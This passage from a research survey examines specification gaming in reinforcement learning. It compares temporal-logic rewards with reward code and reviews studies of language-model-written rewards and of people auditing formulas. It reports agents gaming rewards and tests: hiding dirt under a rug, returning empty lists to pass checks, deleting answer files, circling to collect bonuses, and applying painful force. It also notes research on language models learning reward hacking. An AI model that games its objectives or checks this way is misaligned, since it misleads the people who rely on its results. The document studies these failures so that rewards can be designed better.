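A repair in code can stop every exploit that a formal version stops, but the formal version has some protections built in that a designer writing code would have to think of. A reward machine whose transitions each lead to a new state gives reward only once per stage, and the "always" operator scores a run by its worst moment instead of its average. These features are relevant to the boat, the bicycle, the brick and the falling creatures. They don't help with the gripper, the physics errors or the brick's wrong reference point, because those problems involve what the program measures or what the simulator computes.

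### Propositions that are sometimes wrong

Because a reward machine has memory, a single labelling error can affect later rewards. In the key-and-door machine, state u₁ means that the agent has held the key. If a camera-based detector wrongly detects the key on 1% of steps, with independent errors, a 200-step episode has an 87% chance of at least one false detection. One false detection moves the machine to u₁ for good, and the machine then rewards the agent for an open door even if the agent never had the key. If the lava detector has the same error rate, 87% of safe 200-step episodes end early as failures.

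Reward code without memory recovers from a false report at the next step, but it gives reward again for the next false report. At the same error rate, the `pickup` line gives about two points per episode for keys the agent never touched, while the machine gives at most one. The code is worse if a false report mainly earns points, and the machine is worse if it mainly misdirects the rest of the episode.

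A designer can make the machine wait for three positive reports in a row. If errors are independent, this lowers the chance of a false transition to about 0.02% per episode. But camera errors are seldom independent. If a shadow looks like a key from one particular square, the detector will report a key for as long as the agent stands there. The agent then partly controls the error rate, and training will favour standing on that square if that increases its reward.

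The program could also keep a probability for each machine state instead of a definite answer. Suppose the detector reports a key on 90% of steps when the agent has one and on 10% when it doesn't, and the agent has the key one time in ten. After one positive report, the probability that it holds the key is 50%. After three, it is about 99% if the program treats the reports as independent. But if all three come from the same view of the same shadow, the second and third add no information, and the correct probability is still 50%. An agent rewarded in proportion to the program's estimate can therefore increase its reward by standing still. The soft transitions of Bozkurt and colleagues don't solve this, because they assume the measured position is correct.

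### Satisfying a formula without doing the task

Logic also makes some kinds of gaming easier. Most of them arise from "if" and "eventually", two of the commonest words in a specification.

An office robot might have the rule G(request → F deliver), or "whenever somebody makes a request, the robot eventually delivers". The rule is true if nobody makes a request, so the robot can satisfy it by blocking the door to the request button. Logicians call this vacuous satisfaction. Blocking the door also raises the reward if the program gives one point for each step without an outstanding request. In a 200-step episode with five requests that take 20 steps each, a robot that makes the deliveries scores 100 points and a robot that blocks the door scores 200. Rewarding each delivery instead gives the robot an incentive to provoke requests, much as the office-cleaning robot gains by making messes.

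Lehman and colleagues report a real case of this kind. Researchers at MIT Lincoln Labs used GenProg, a system that repairs software by evolution, on a faulty sorting program. The tests checked whether the numbers in the output were in order. GenProg changed the program so that it always returned an empty list. Although the test wasn't written in temporal logic, it had the same form as the robot's rule. It required something of every number in the output, so a list with no numbers passed.

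Reward code can have the same loophole. A line that subtracts a point "if a request is pending" gives the robot an incentive to prevent requests. The loophole may be easier to find in a formula, because the implication arrow marks where to look and automatic tests for vacuity exist. The simplest protection is to generate requests in a part of the simulation that the robot can't influence.

Designers often write a specification as an assumption about the environment followed by a guarantee about the agent's behaviour. For a warehouse robot, this might be "if people always stay at least two metres away, the robot never hits a shelf". If the robot drives up to somebody, the assumption is false, so the formula is true however many shelves the robot hits.

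Robustness can even reward the robot for breaking the assumption. "If A then B" means "not A, or B", so its robustness is the larger of the margin by which A fails and the margin by which B holds. Suppose A says that people are at least two metres away. When the robot comes within half a metre of a person, A fails by at least 1.5 metres, so the formula scores at least 1.5. A designer who mentioned people to limit the robot's responsibility has in effect rewarded it for approaching them. Adding a separate rule that the robot must keep its distance fixes this example, but the designer has to find every assumption the robot can break.

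In a tournament of five-in-a-row on an unlimited board, run for a university class in 1997, one evolved player won many games by opening with a move extremely far away. The other students' programs enlarged their record of the board to include that square, ran out of memory and crashed, which forfeited the game. Each of these wins satisfied the formula "eventually win". An experiment with GenProg scored programs by how closely their output matched files of correct answers. One program deleted the files, after which it and all its competitors received perfect scores.

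The formula "eventually deliver" sets no deadline. If a run has no end, no amount of waiting proves the formula false, because the delivery might still come. A program that only penalises violations will therefore never penalise a robot that waits forever. Similarly, when researchers limited how much processor time a program could use, GenProg evolved programs that slept forever and so stayed within the limit.

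Ending the episode solves only part of the problem. A single delivery at the last step satisfies G(request → F deliver) for every earlier request, so the robot can ignore people until then. In a finite episode, "always eventually recharge" is true exactly when the robot is recharging at the last step, whatever happened earlier, so the rule is weaker than it sounds. Time limits in signal temporal logic, such as F[0,30] deliver, avoid both problems, but a designer can write "eventually" without choosing a time limit.

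### The robot that covered the dirt

*Specification Gaming and a Constrained Reinforcement Learning Mitigation in a Cleaning Gridworld* (Osei, 2026) trains a robot in a version of an old thought experiment, in which a cleaning robot hides a mess instead of removing it. The robot moves on a board of 25 squares with four patches of dirt and a bin. It can vacuum up one patch at a time and carry it to the bin, or cover the dirt with a rug. Its reward comes from a sensor that counts the squares without visible dirt, so a covered patch earns the same reward as a clean square.

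An agent trained on this reward for 500 episodes covered two of the four dirt patches and delivered nothing to the bin. The sensor counted 23 clean squares out of a possible 24. A robot that covered all four patches would satisfy the formula "eventually no dirt is visible". It would not satisfy "every patch eventually reaches the bin", but that formula requires a labelling function that can detect deliveries.

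Osei's remedy keeps the sensor reward and adds a cost of one for each patch that the robot covers, and one if it still carries undelivered dirt at the end. In this grid world, every patch that disappears from the sensor is either delivered, covered or still in the robot's possession when the episode ends. It follows that

sensor gain = deliveries + cost

for every policy and every episode. If a designer caps the cost at K, for instance by stopping the episode, the number of deliveries can't be less than the sensor gain minus K. Osei proved this bound but didn't train an agent under a hard cap. The experiment used a fixed penalty of two points per unit of cost.

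The agent trained with the penalty covered nothing and delivered two of the four patches. The paper also describes it as free of abandonment, but records a cost of one for it. Since the agent covered nothing, that cost must come from a patch it picked up and never delivered. The figures for the first agent are also slightly inconsistent. It started with 20 clean squares and ended with 23, a gain of three, but the paper's check of the equation uses a gain of two.

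The penalty's timing may explain the undelivered patch. The robot earns a point as soon as it picks up dirt, but the penalty for keeping it comes only at the last step. With the paper's discount factor of 0.95, a two-point penalty 14 or more steps away counts for less than one point, so picking up dirt early and keeping it still scores higher than leaving it alone. The robot's inputs also don't include the time, so its policy can't adjust to how close the penalty is.

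The effect of the penalty alone is hard to judge, because the second agent also trained for 300 more episodes, and half of each training batch came from demonstrations of honest cleaning. In an earlier version of the method, new experience gradually overwrote those demonstrations in memory, and the agent's deliveries fell back towards the first agent's level despite the penalty. Both agents trained on a single layout.

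A more basic limitation is that a designer who can measure the cost can already compute the true reward, because the equation makes deliveries equal to the sensor gain minus the cost. Osei presents the method as suited to cases where the true objective isn't available for training, but it works here because the designer can detect every way of cheating. A formula that forbids covering dirt and requires the robot to deliver whatever it picks up would depend on the same detectors.

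### More capable agents

*The Effects of Reward Misspecification* (Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt, 2022) examines whether gaming grows as agents become more capable. The experiments are several years old and used small networks by current standards, but they varied capability systematically, which a collection of cases can't do. The researchers wrote nine imperfect rewards for simulators of road traffic, an epidemic and insulin treatment, and for the Atari game Riverraid. Some gave the right considerations the wrong weights, some replaced one quantity with another, and one measured the right quantity in too small an area. For each reward, they trained policies whose networks differed in size by a factor of at least 100.

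Larger networks usually earned more of the written reward and less of the intended one. In four of the five settings where the intended reward fell, it dropped suddenly once the network reached a certain size. In one of these four, an agent controlled some of the cars joining a motorway. The intended objective was a short average journey time, but the written reward was for a high average speed. With small networks, the controlled cars merged, which slowed the others slightly. With larger networks, they stopped on the slip road. Traffic on the motorway then flowed faster, and because far more cars were on the motorway than on the slip road, the average speed rose even though the cars on the slip road remained stuck.

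"Average speed is always at least 25" would be open to the same trick, but "Every car on the slip road eventually merges" would be open to it only if the agent could also keep cars from reaching the slip road. The sudden drops support Krakovna and colleagues' warning against trusting a reward just because a weak learner hasn't exploited it. In most of the settings that Pan and colleagues checked, the written and intended rewards had a strong positive correlation, yet gaming still occurred.

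Some of the five settings are debatable examples of specification gaming. In the insulin simulator, the written reward was based on the patient's health risk, and the intended one was based on the cost of treatment to a patient with little money. Larger networks reduced the risk further but used more insulin. At the paper's prices of $1,350 for an emergency visit and $0.32 for a unit of insulin, preventing one visit saves money only if it takes fewer than about 4,200 extra units. Many people would call the more expensive treatment better medicine, and whether it counts as gaming depends on which objective the designer had in mind.

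The count of five also depends on how capability is measured. One of the Riverraid rewards put too little weight on smooth movement. The researchers didn't count it because larger networks did no worse on the intended reward, but longer training lowered the intended reward after an initial rise. In the other Riverraid setting, the intended reward and the one used for training moved together as networks grew, though some agents found a bug that held the plane still at the start of the level.

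Pan and colleagues also tried to detect gaming after training by comparing each policy's actions with those of a smaller policy that people had approved. Each detector they report did little better than chance, or worse, on at least one task.

### How often does gaming happen?

A rate of five in nine is weak evidence about ordinary reward design, because Pan and colleagues made the rewards faulty on purpose. Collections of cases are even less suited to estimating a rate. Lehman and colleagues asked researchers for anecdotes, received 90 submissions and chose 32 for what they call a "greatest hits" collection. Nobody counted the experiments in which evolution produced what the researcher wanted. Lehman and colleagues think a badly chosen fitness function is probably the most common source of surprise in their field, but that doesn't show how often experiments produce such surprises.

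Collections also tend to contain the more conspicuous cases, because somebody has to notice the behaviour first. A somersaulting creature is hard to miss on video, but a robot that wears out its motors slightly faster than necessary may never attract attention, although its reward could be just as faulty.

The collections also do not show that formulas are safer. They contain many game scores, fitness functions and weighted sums and hardly any temporal formulas, but far fewer people have trained agents on temporal formulas. A fair comparison would need the number of attempts with each kind of objective as well as the number of failures.

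Deliberate attempts to produce gaming can also fail. EleutherAI's *Investigating reward hacking* describes about 750 programming problems with 26 kinds of exploit, built to study how language models learn to hack rewards. Reinforcement learning produced less hacking than the researchers expected. They suspect that the Qwen 3 models they trained tend not to generalise hacking from one problem to another. In fine-tuning experiments, GPT-OSS models generalised it much more readily, so a reward with a known loophole may produce much more gaming in one model than in another.

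## Training experiments with rewards and formulas written by language models

Researchers can estimate how often agents hack generated rewards by training an agent on every reward function that a language model writes and counting the failures.

### How often generated reward code fails

Yang, Tong and colleagues (2026), in *Causal Reward World Models*, made such a count for two systems on 20 simulated tasks in which two robot hands handle objects such as pots, pens and scissors. One system was Eureka, and the other was URDP, from *Uncertainty-aware Reward Design Process*, in which a language model writes the structure of the reward and a statistical search tunes its weights.

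| Outcome | Eureka | URDP |
|---|---|---|
| Agents gamed the reward | 10.4% | 4.7% |
| The reward taught agents nothing | 21.2% | 12.6% |

The researchers counted a reward function as gamed if the agent earned a lot of reward while failing the task, and as teaching nothing if both the reward and the success rate stayed near zero. Leaving out the functions that taught nothing makes sense, because an agent that never earns reward has no chance to game it. Among the rest, agents gamed about 13% of Eureka's reward functions and 5% of URDP's.

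These percentages cover all the rewards the systems generated, not just the ones they kept. At a rate of 10.4%, a batch of 16 candidates has an 83% chance of containing at least one gamed reward, if the failures are independent. Eureka's search would usually discard a reward whose agent fails the task, but somebody who trains on a single reward function from a language model has no such filter. However, the count leaves out any policy that meets the benchmark's success condition in a way the designer wouldn't want.

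In one of the gamed cases, the hands had to open a pair of scissors. The language model added a reward for the scissors being open, so the agent held them slightly open and collected the reward without completing the task. "Scissors open" looks right to a reader who knows the goal, and it would also look right as a proposition in a formula. Either version would need a minimum angle to exclude this behaviour.

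In another task, the hands had to lift a pot. The model rewarded the pot's upward speed, and the agent learned nothing because this signal, though it also seems relevant, was too noisy.

Yang and colleagues ran experiments to find out which reward components matter. They took about 140 reward functions for 14 of the tasks, varied the weights of each in 30 ways, and trained a policy on every version, for a total of 4,200 training runs. They used the results to build a graph of which components affect success, and told the language model to give a weight of zero to any component that the graph did not connect to success. On the six remaining tasks, the resulting policies succeeded in 85% of attempts on average. When the language model instead inferred the graph from the task description and the list of observations, the average was 9%.

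That result raises concerns about auditing reward code by having a language model read it. DeepSeek-V3.2 chose the wrong components even though it had the names and the task description. But it also had to write a reward around its own faulty graph, so the drop probably overstates how badly it would review a finished function.

Researchers can also test a reward function without training anything, by checking how it scores recorded behaviour. In the same study, people steered a real robot by remote control through three tasks: picking up a cube, lifting a pot and opening scissors. They recorded 25 successful and 25 failed attempts at each. The researchers compared every success with every failure, which gives 625 pairs per task, and counted how often a reward function gave the success more reward per step. Random guessing would pick the success in about half of the pairs.

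Rewards the language model wrote in a single attempt, without Eureka's search, were right for 62.5% of pairs on the cube task and did no better than chance on the other two. Rewards it wrote with the graph were right for 96.5% of pairs on average.

A reward function can pass this test and still have a loophole, because the test compares average reward per step, while an agent maximises total reward. For example, if a successful attempt lasts 100 steps and earns 0.5 points per step, and a stalled attempt lasts 500 steps and earns 0.2 points per step, the function passes. Without discounting, however, the agent earns 50 points by succeeding and 100 by stalling. The recorded failures also came from people steering a robot, so they are unlikely to include the exploits an agent would find in training.

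### Walking in circles for 0.02 points a step

In *When LLM Reward Design Fails*, Wang, Tang and colleagues (2026) studied a task almost identical to the running example. In DoorKey-8×8, an agent on a small grid has to take a key, unlock a door and reach a goal. Claude Haiku 4.5 wrote the reward functions from a plain-language description. The functions could store information between steps, so a one-time bonus was easy to write.

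The generated functions had two common faults. Some gave the agent small bonuses so often that they outweighed the reward for reaching the goal, a fault the researchers call reward flooding. Others relied on a misreading of the simulator, such as treating the code number for "turn left" as a direction of travel. Less often, the bonuses were too small to guide the agent.

One function with the flooding fault gave 0.02 points for every step forward. The agent learned to walk in circles and reached the goal in about 5% of episodes.

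The training used a discount factor of 0.99. Suppose reaching the goal earns one point and ends the episode, and the agent walks round a loop with three steps forward for each turn. Turning earns nothing, so the loop earns 0.015 points per step on average. Delaying the goal by one step reduces its value by 1%, or 0.01 points, so the agent gains by continuing to circle even when it is right beside the goal. Over a long episode, circling is worth about 1.5 points, compared with about one for going straight to the goal.

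If the bonus were 0.01 points instead of 0.02, the agent would earn 0.0075 points per step from the loop and should go to the goal instead. The two functions would look equally harmless to a reader. As with the `near` line, the break-even point depends on a discount factor that is not in the code.

The key-and-door reward machine gives nothing for walking, so it would not have this fault. But adding rewards along the way was reasonable, because agents rewarded only at the goal reached it in 2.3% of episodes, while agents with bonuses written and tuned by people reached it in 100%.

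Results varied greatly between the functions the model wrote. Over ten runs, each with its own generated function, the success rate averaged 58.3%, with a standard deviation of 47.3 percentage points. That is close to the largest possible spread, so most runs must have either nearly always succeeded or nearly always failed.

Wang and colleagues trained agents on five reward functions, with five random seeds each, to separate the effect of the function from the effect of chance in training. They estimated that the choice of function accounted for 96% of the variance in results on DoorKey-8×8, a grid task, but only 7% on Hopper, a simulated one-legged robot. Both estimates are rough because 25 runs are few for this purpose. If they are approximately right, an auditor who could recognise a good function could predict most of the variation in results on DoorKey-8×8 but little of it on Hopper.

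### Feedback, controls and false alarms

The researchers then tried to repair the faulty functions. They trained an agent for 500 episodes, and a program compared the agent's reward with its success rate to identify a likely fault. The language model used this information to revise the function, up to three times. In one run, the first version gave the agent 0.01 points for each step on which it held the key, which could add up to one point after discounting over a long episode. The final version removed this reward, and the agent trained with it succeeded in 99% of episodes.

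On average, revision raised success from 58.3% to 97.6% on DoorKey-8×8 and from 31.2% to 86.7% on KeyCorridor, a related task with rooms along a corridor. Longer training doesn't explain the gain, because agents trained with unrevised functions for the same total number of episodes averaged only 57.9% on DoorKey-8×8. But on LavaGap, where the agent has to get past a strip of lava, the revised functions did worse than the plain reward for reaching the goal, with 54.4% success compared with 64.4%.

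To find out which part of the feedback mattered, the researchers removed it piece by piece:

| What the language model received | DoorKey-8×8 | KeyCorridor |
|---|---|---|
| No feedback, one attempt | 58.3% | 31.2% |
| Success rate and average reward | 68.6% | 11.5% |
| The same, with a fixed list of common faults | 87.6% | 70.7% |
| The same, with the fault that the program suspected | 97.6% | 86.7% |

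Much of the gain came from the fixed list of warnings about frequent small rewards, confused action numbers and weak bonuses. The list was the same for every function, so it contained no diagnosis. Naming the suspected fault may have helped further, but the difference between the last two rows could be due to chance.

In a stricter experiment, the researchers gave three language models the list and a complete description of the simulator before their first attempts, then compared those attempts with revised versions on both tasks. Claude Opus 5 improved from 91.1% to 99.9% on DoorKey-8×8 and from 84.2% to 99.9% on KeyCorridor. DeepSeek V4 Pro reached 99.5% on DoorKey-8×8 at the first attempt, and Haiku's revised functions did slightly worse than its first ones on KeyCorridor. None of the six differences was statistically significant after correction for multiple comparisons. A simpler search,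 in which Haiku wrote two candidates and revised the better one using only its scores, did at least as well on average as the version with diagnoses.

With the complete description, every function the researchers evaluated also used only documented fields and valid actions. So the original prompt was largely responsible for the errors about the simulator, and counts of errors in generated reward code will depend heavily on the information the model was given.

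The program's check for gaming raised an alarm when the agent averaged more than 0.5 points but succeeded in fewer than 20% of episodes. This describes both the circling agent and an agent that is halfway through learning. For example, if a function gives 0.5 points each for the key and the door, an agent that can get both but hasn't yet found the goal scores a full point. That sets off the alarm, and the language model then changes a reward that was working.

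This may have happened on KeyCorridor, where success rose from 71% to 100% when the researchers switched the check off. Success on DoorKey-8×8 hardly changed. The size of the improvement on KeyCorridor is very uncertain because each condition had three runs and the results varied widely.

The false alarms on simulated running and hopping robots are much clearer. Those tasks have no success condition, so the program recorded a success rate of zero alongside average rewards of around 2,000 and raised the alarm in every round. The language model responded by removing useful parts of the reward. On Hopper, the final average score was 525, compared with 882 for an agent trained on the simulator's standard reward for the same total number of episodes. The researchers replaced the check with one that detects falling or stagnant returns, which ended these false alarms but did not reliably improve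 the policies.

A reward machine could support a better check, because its state records how much of the task the agent has completed. A program could then distinguish an agent that circles without the key from one that has opened the door and is looking for the goal. Reward code that logs each bonus separately provides much the same information, but the check has to use it.

### High scores and strange movement

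Even success rates can hide gaming. *RDA* (2026), which introduced the method of judging policies from video frames, notes that Eureka revises its rewards using only numerical statistics. A normal walk and a strange movement can get the same score, in which case they can't be distinguished by numbers alone.

For *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design*, two people watched 257 clips of policies that had trained on generated rewards. They rated on five-point scales whether the robot did the task and whether it did so in the way they expected, which the paper calls naturalness. Of these policies, 67 were for a simulated humanoid that had to walk or crawl. Nine of the 67 earned more than 75% of the benchmark's hand-written reference reward, but the raters judged all nine unnatural, with scores of two or less.

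Both raters were authors of the paper, but they did not know which method had produced each clip. They agreed well on whether a robot had done its task and less well on how natural it looked. They had little to disagree about with the humanoids, since 70 of the 73 naturalness ratings were the lowest possible. This also weakens the finding about the nine high scorers, because it would be unsurprising for all nine to look unnatural even if high scores had nothing to do with it.

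Two short scripts that the researchers wrote by hand gave stronger evidence that the score was faulty. One made the humanoid hop while facing backwards, and the other made it rock in place. Both earned about as much reference reward as the best trained policies. People had written that reward, so language models did not introduce the fault. But most of the search methods selected generated rewards whose policies earned the most reference reward, so they favoured any strange movement that the reference reward failed to exclude. A formula that required an upright body and a speed of about one metre per second would also accept the backwards hop, unless it specified which way the robot should face.

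The worst behaviour appeared in a simulated care task where a robot arm scratches an itch on a person's arm. One policy scored well on the reference reward but at one point pressed with more than 3,000 newtons, roughly the weight of 300 kilograms. The BIRD paper notes that this is enough to cause severe pain.

The reference reward for this task includes terms for contact force, but it adds up rewards over 1,000 steps, so good scores at other steps can outweigh one moment of excessive force. The formula "the force is always below 50 newtons" would give the same episode a robustness below −2,950, however well the rest of it went. This advantage of "always" depends on the designer thinking of the limit and the program keeping the minimum when it computes the reward. Watching the robot is a poor substitute because force is hard to see. On the care tasks, raters' judgments of whether the robot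 had succeeded correlated with the benchmark score at only 0.36, compared with 0.78 on a set of simpler robot-arm tasks.

Designers can also ask the language model for safe behaviour, as Ma and colleagues did with GPT-4 in 2024. The plain Eureka policy that failed to walk on their real four-legged robot was trained without this request and without any variation in the simulator's physics. A policy trained with the request, but still without the variation, walked at 1.21 metres per second. The two rewards came from separate searches, so part of the difference may be luck. GPT-4 is also an old model, and current ones may add safety terms to a reward without being asked.

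### The same robot trained on formulas and on code

The comparisons described so far used formulas and other rewards that people had written. *From LLM-Generated Specifications to Learned Quadruped Locomotion* (Atasever, Azbijari and colleagues, 2026) compares formulas with reward code, both written by language models. A simulated four-legged robot had to move forward at nine target speeds, from 0.3 to 2.1 metres per second. GPT-5.5 and Qwen 3.6 each wrote a set of STL formulas. GPT-5.5 also wrote reward code, using a method adapted from Text2Reward. The learning algorithm, the network and the training commands stayed the same, and only the reward changed.

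The language models wrote the structure of each formula but not its numbers. A typical structure is "the body's tilt always stays below φ_max". The researchers took the numbers from recordings of expert controllers, with 50 recordings for each of three speed ranges. They set upper limits from the high end of the experts' values and lower limits from the low end.

They then applied what they call expert-consistency filtering, which discards any formula whose median robustness on the recordings is negative, meaning that the experts violate it more than half the time. The filter removes requirements that are too strict or that conflict with good movement. It can't detect missing requirements or ones so loose that every movement satisfies them.

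To turn the formulas into a reward, the program sorted them into groups for safety, speed and gait. Within each group it combined the margins with a smooth minimum, here a weighted average that gives the lowest margin the most weight. This average is never below the true minimum, so it can be positive even when a requirement has failed. For example, margins of 0.5 and −0.1 give about +0.11 when the weighting parameter β is 1, and about −0.10 when β is 10.

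The program then mapped each group's score to the range from −1 to 1 and took a weighted sum of the three scores, so requirements in different groups could still offset each other.

In one half of the experiment, the objective did not specify a gait. Whether trained with GPT-5.5's formulas or its code, the robot kept to the target speed in every attempt at all nine speeds. It also moved badly in both cases, using a bounding gait at every speed. At 0.3 metres per second, its legs moved rapidly while its body bounced up and down.

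An attempt counted as a success if its average forward speed was within 15% of the target, so with a target of 0.3 metres per second, any average between 0.255 and 0.345 counted. Neither the formulas nor the code required a suitable gait, and the results were the same. Writing the objective in logic did not prevent this omission.

In the other half, the objective prescribed a walking trot at low speeds, a trot at medium speeds and a bound at high speeds. This comparison also included formulas that people had written:

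| Reward | Speeds at which the robot kept to the target | Speeds at which it used the prescribed gait |
|---|---|---|
| Human-written formulas | All nine | All nine |
| Qwen 3.6 formulas | All nine | Four, from 1.6 m/s up |
| GPT-5.5 formulas | Six, up to 1.6 m/s | Five, and partly at a sixth |
| GPT-5.5 code | Six, up to 1.6 m/s | Three, up to 0.7 m/s |

At 1.9 metres per second and above, every attempt by the robot trained on code ended early, through a fall or a similar failure. The robot trained on Qwen's formulas stayed up and kept to the target speed in every attempt. Atasever and colleagues present this as the clearest difference between the two approaches.

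However, that comparison changes the language model as well as the form of the reward. When GPT-5.5 wrote both, the robot succeeded at the same six speeds with formulas as with code. With the formulas, it stayed upright at the highest speeds and used the right gait more often, but with the code it used less energy at all six speeds. In the half of the experiment without a prescribed gait, the code clearly did better than Qwen's formulas, which failed in every attempt at 1.6 metres per second and above.

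The expert recordings are a more serious problem for the comparison. They provided suitable thresholds for the formulas and a way to remove the worst candidates, while GPT-5.5 had to choose the numbers in its reward code without them. A fairer test would fit the constants in the code to the same recordings. However, the expert controllers themselves missed the target speed in every attempt at 1.9 metres per second and above, so the Qwen result was not simply a copy of their success. Training covered speeds only up to 1.9, so the tests at 2.0 and 2.1 measured how well each policy handled speeds outside its training range.

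The temporal part of the logic may have contributed very little. The operator "always" applied to a window of recent steps. The researchers tried windows that reached back 1, 5, 10, 20 or 30 steps and kept the best one for each language model. With a prescribed gait, Qwen's formulas led to success at every speed only when the window reached back one step (0.02 seconds). With 30 steps, average success fell to 27.8%.

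The likely reason is that a long window makes the reward depend on the robot's worst recent moment. If the robot stumbles and recovers at once, the stumble can keep the reward low for another 30 steps, so good actions during that time appear to achieve nothing. But with a window of one step, "always" means little more than a condition on the current state, which reward code can express just as easily. The formal approach then adds only an explicit list of requirements, each with its own threshold and margin. That list may still help an auditor, who can check each requirement's margin while the robot moves.

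Even so, including a requirement in the list does not guarantee the behaviour. The objective prescribed a gait for each of the nine speeds, but the robot trained on Qwen's formulas used a different gait at five of them while matching the target speed perfectly. Good speed control can make up for the wrong gait in the weighted sum, which could explain this result. The formulas may also have described the gaits poorly. The human-written formulas produced the right gait at every speed, so the use of logic itself was not at fault.

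The results come from 20 attempts at each speed, which measure how consistently a trained policy behaves but not how the results would change with new formulas, a new reward function or another training run. On the hopping robot, Wang and colleagues attributed about 30% of the variance to the random seed in training and most of the rest to causes they could not separate, so the rewards could well rank differently if the quadruped experiment were repeated.

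## Studies of people checking formulas and reward functions

The people who rated robot videos judged behaviour after training, but an auditor has to predict it from the text of the objective. Researchers at MIT Lincoln Laboratory, a US defence research centre, have measured how well people do this with temporal logic formulas. The evidence on reward functions is less direct and comes from studies of people writing them and from a review of published ones.

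### Judging whether a formula guarantees a win

Siu, Leahy and Mann (2023), in *STL: Surprisingly Tricky Logic*, asked 62 adults to check STL formulas for a simple game of capture the flag. Blue agents on a grid had to fetch a flag and bring it home while avoiding red agents, which never moved. Participants saw a starting position and a formula that limited the blue team's plans, and chose one of three answers:

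- The formula is valid, because every plan that satisfies it wins.
- It is invalid, because no plan satisfies it.
- It is invalid, because some plan satisfies it and still loses.

A formula of the last kind is open to specification gaming. The task was easier than a real audit in one respect because participants knew exactly what counted as a win.

Most participants were volunteers from the general public. The researchers also recruited people from formal methods research groups, which develop mathematically exact ways to specify and check systems. Everyone received an introduction to the notation and practice questions with feedback, then judged 30 of 60 possible cases. The formulas had between 17 and 49 symbols. Some appeared as raw formulas, others as indented English text or decision trees.

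Participants judged 45% of cases correctly on average, with a standard deviation of 20 percentage points. Random guessing would score 33%. But half of the 60 cases were valid, so someone who always answered "valid" would expect to score 50%.

Many participants leaned towards judging formulas valid. They were right about most of the valid formulas and wrong about most of those that allowed a losing plan. Siu and colleagues suggest that people may have looked for one winning plan and stopped when they found it. An auditor who works this way would approve F(key ∧ F(door ∧ F goal)), the key-and-door formula without the lava condition, because a safe route satisfies it.

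Participants' confidence barely predicted their accuracy. It was only 0.09 standard deviations higher when they were right than when they were wrong. The 13 who knew formal methods well were highly confident whether they were right or wrong.

Neither the format nor the complexity of a formula had a significant effect on accuracy. Participants preferred the English text but did no better with it, so unfamiliar symbols are unlikely to be the main obstacle. The hard part is probably thinking of all the plans that a set of rules permits, and readers still have to do that when the rules are in English.

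The same paper examined how researchers support the claim that formal specifications are easy for people to interpret. Its search for temporal logic papers from 2012 to 2022 found 25 that made this claim. Three cited social science research to support it, and none had tested it on anyone but the authors.

### Making people draw examples first

In a follow-up, *STL: Still Tricky Logic*, Hurley, Paleja and colleagues (2024) tested whether people judge formulas better when they have to work through examples. The 55 participants saw a similar game, in which one agent had to reach a target within 30 steps and keep its distance from motionless opponents. This time they could answer only "valid" or "invalid".

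One group only had to answer, while the other two first had to draw paths on the grid. Answering "valid" required three paths that satisfied the formula and won, and answering "invalid" required one that satisfied it and lost. For one of these two groups, a program rejected any path that broke the formula.

| Group | Correct answers (standard deviation) | Average time |
|---|---|---|
| Answer only | 62% (13) | 20 minutes |
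| Draw paths, no feedback | 66% (16) | 36 minutes |
| Draw paths, with feedback | 67% (16) | 40 minutes |

Overall accuracy was 65%, with a standard deviation of 15 points. Every group did better than chance, and the differences between groups were not significant. This doesn't rule out a useful benefit, because each group had 13 to 15 members after the researchers excluded eight people who gave up, and a study of that size was likely to detect only a difference of about 15 points or more.

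Most of the rise from 45% to 65% probably comes from having fewer answers to choose from. If people either know the answer or guess at random, they knew it in about 18% of cases in the first study and 30% in the second. This calculation is rough because the guesses in the first study clearly weren't random.

The drawings also suggest that some people gave the correct answer for the wrong reason. Without feedback, 34% of the paths broke the formula they were meant to satisfy. When a formula was invalid, people who correctly rejected it were less likely to have drawn a path that satisfied it than people who wrongly approved it. Some who rejected a faulty formula had therefore not found its fault, but had drawn a losing path that the formula already ruled out. A designer who relied on their example would have tried to fix a problem the formula didn't have.

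One participant had a better method. They imagined that the robot was "suicidal" and trying to get caught, then checked whether the formula would stop it. An audit for specification gaming requires a similar approach.

### Errors in reading and writing formulas

Greenman, Saarinen and colleagues (2022), in *Little Tricky Logic*, examined which parts of temporal logic people misunderstand. They used LTL formulas about a panel of coloured lights, and later about a locomotive. A first round with 90 students produced the questions for three further groups, whose error rates were as follows:

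| Task | 57 students | 29 researchers | 11 students thinking aloud |
|---|---|---|---|
| Put a formula into English | 23% wrong | 15% wrong | 24% wrong |
| Put an English sentence into a formula | 47% wrong | 28% wrong | 47% wrong |

The researchers chose questions that had tripped up the first group, so the rates are probably higher than they would be for everyday formulas.

The commonest error in writing was to leave out "always". In the key-and-door task, this would give

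F(key ∧ F(door ∧ F goal)) ∧ ¬lava

Without the G, the last part of the formula applies only to the first step, when the agent isn't on lava anyway. The agent can then cross any amount of lava without violating the formula.

Writers mostly left out operators such as "always", while readers mostly added ones that weren't there. For example, the formula Red → X X X Red means that if the red light is on at the first step, it is also on three steps later, but sixteen answers treated it as a rule for every step. If a writer forgets "always" and a reviewer supplies it from habit, they will agree on the same wrong reading of the formula, so the reviewer could easily miss the mistake.

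"Until" caused trouble as well. The formula p U q requires q to happen eventually, but about half of the 57 students and nine of the 11 thought that q might never happen. Others believed that p has to stop when q begins. Some people also wrote G Red U ¬Red where Red U ¬Red was correct. Greenman and colleagues mistakenly describe G Red U ¬Red as impossible to satisfy. It is true whenever the light is off at the first step, because the left-hand side of "until" then doesn't have to hold.

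Greenman, Prasad and colleagues (2024) extended the surveys to LTLf, the version of LTL for finite sequences, in *Misconceptions in Finite-Trace and Infinite-Trace Linear Temporal Logic*. They tested three groups who already knew LTL and again found mistakes, even among experts. Some of the mistakes were of kinds that earlier research had not identified.

### Practitioners writing reward functions

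In *The Perils of Trial-and-Error Reward Design*, Booth, Knox and colleagues (2023) gave 30 people trained in reinforcement learning, most of them PhD students, an hour to produce the best agent they could for a small grid world. The grid has food in one corner and water in another. The agent is hungry unless it has just eaten, can eat only when it isn't thirsty, and has a 10% chance of becoming thirsty at each step. Its score is the number of steps, out of 200, on which it isn't hungry.

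Each reward function consisted of four numbers, one for each combination of hunger and thirst, and participants could train agents to test their ideas. Even so, 53% submitted a function whose best policy failed at the task in at least one layout. The best policy succeeded for 83% of the functions when food and water were in neighbouring corners, but for only 47% when they were in opposite corners.

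One participant submitted these rewards:

| | Thirsty | Not thirsty |
|---|---|---|
| **Hungry** | −1 | 0.3 |
| **Not hungry** | −0.35 | 1 |

The best policy under these rewards is to stay at the water and drink forever. The agent then earns 0.3 points on most steps, while a trip to the food risks a series of steps at −1. The rewards still look sensible, because the best state earns the most and the worst state the least.

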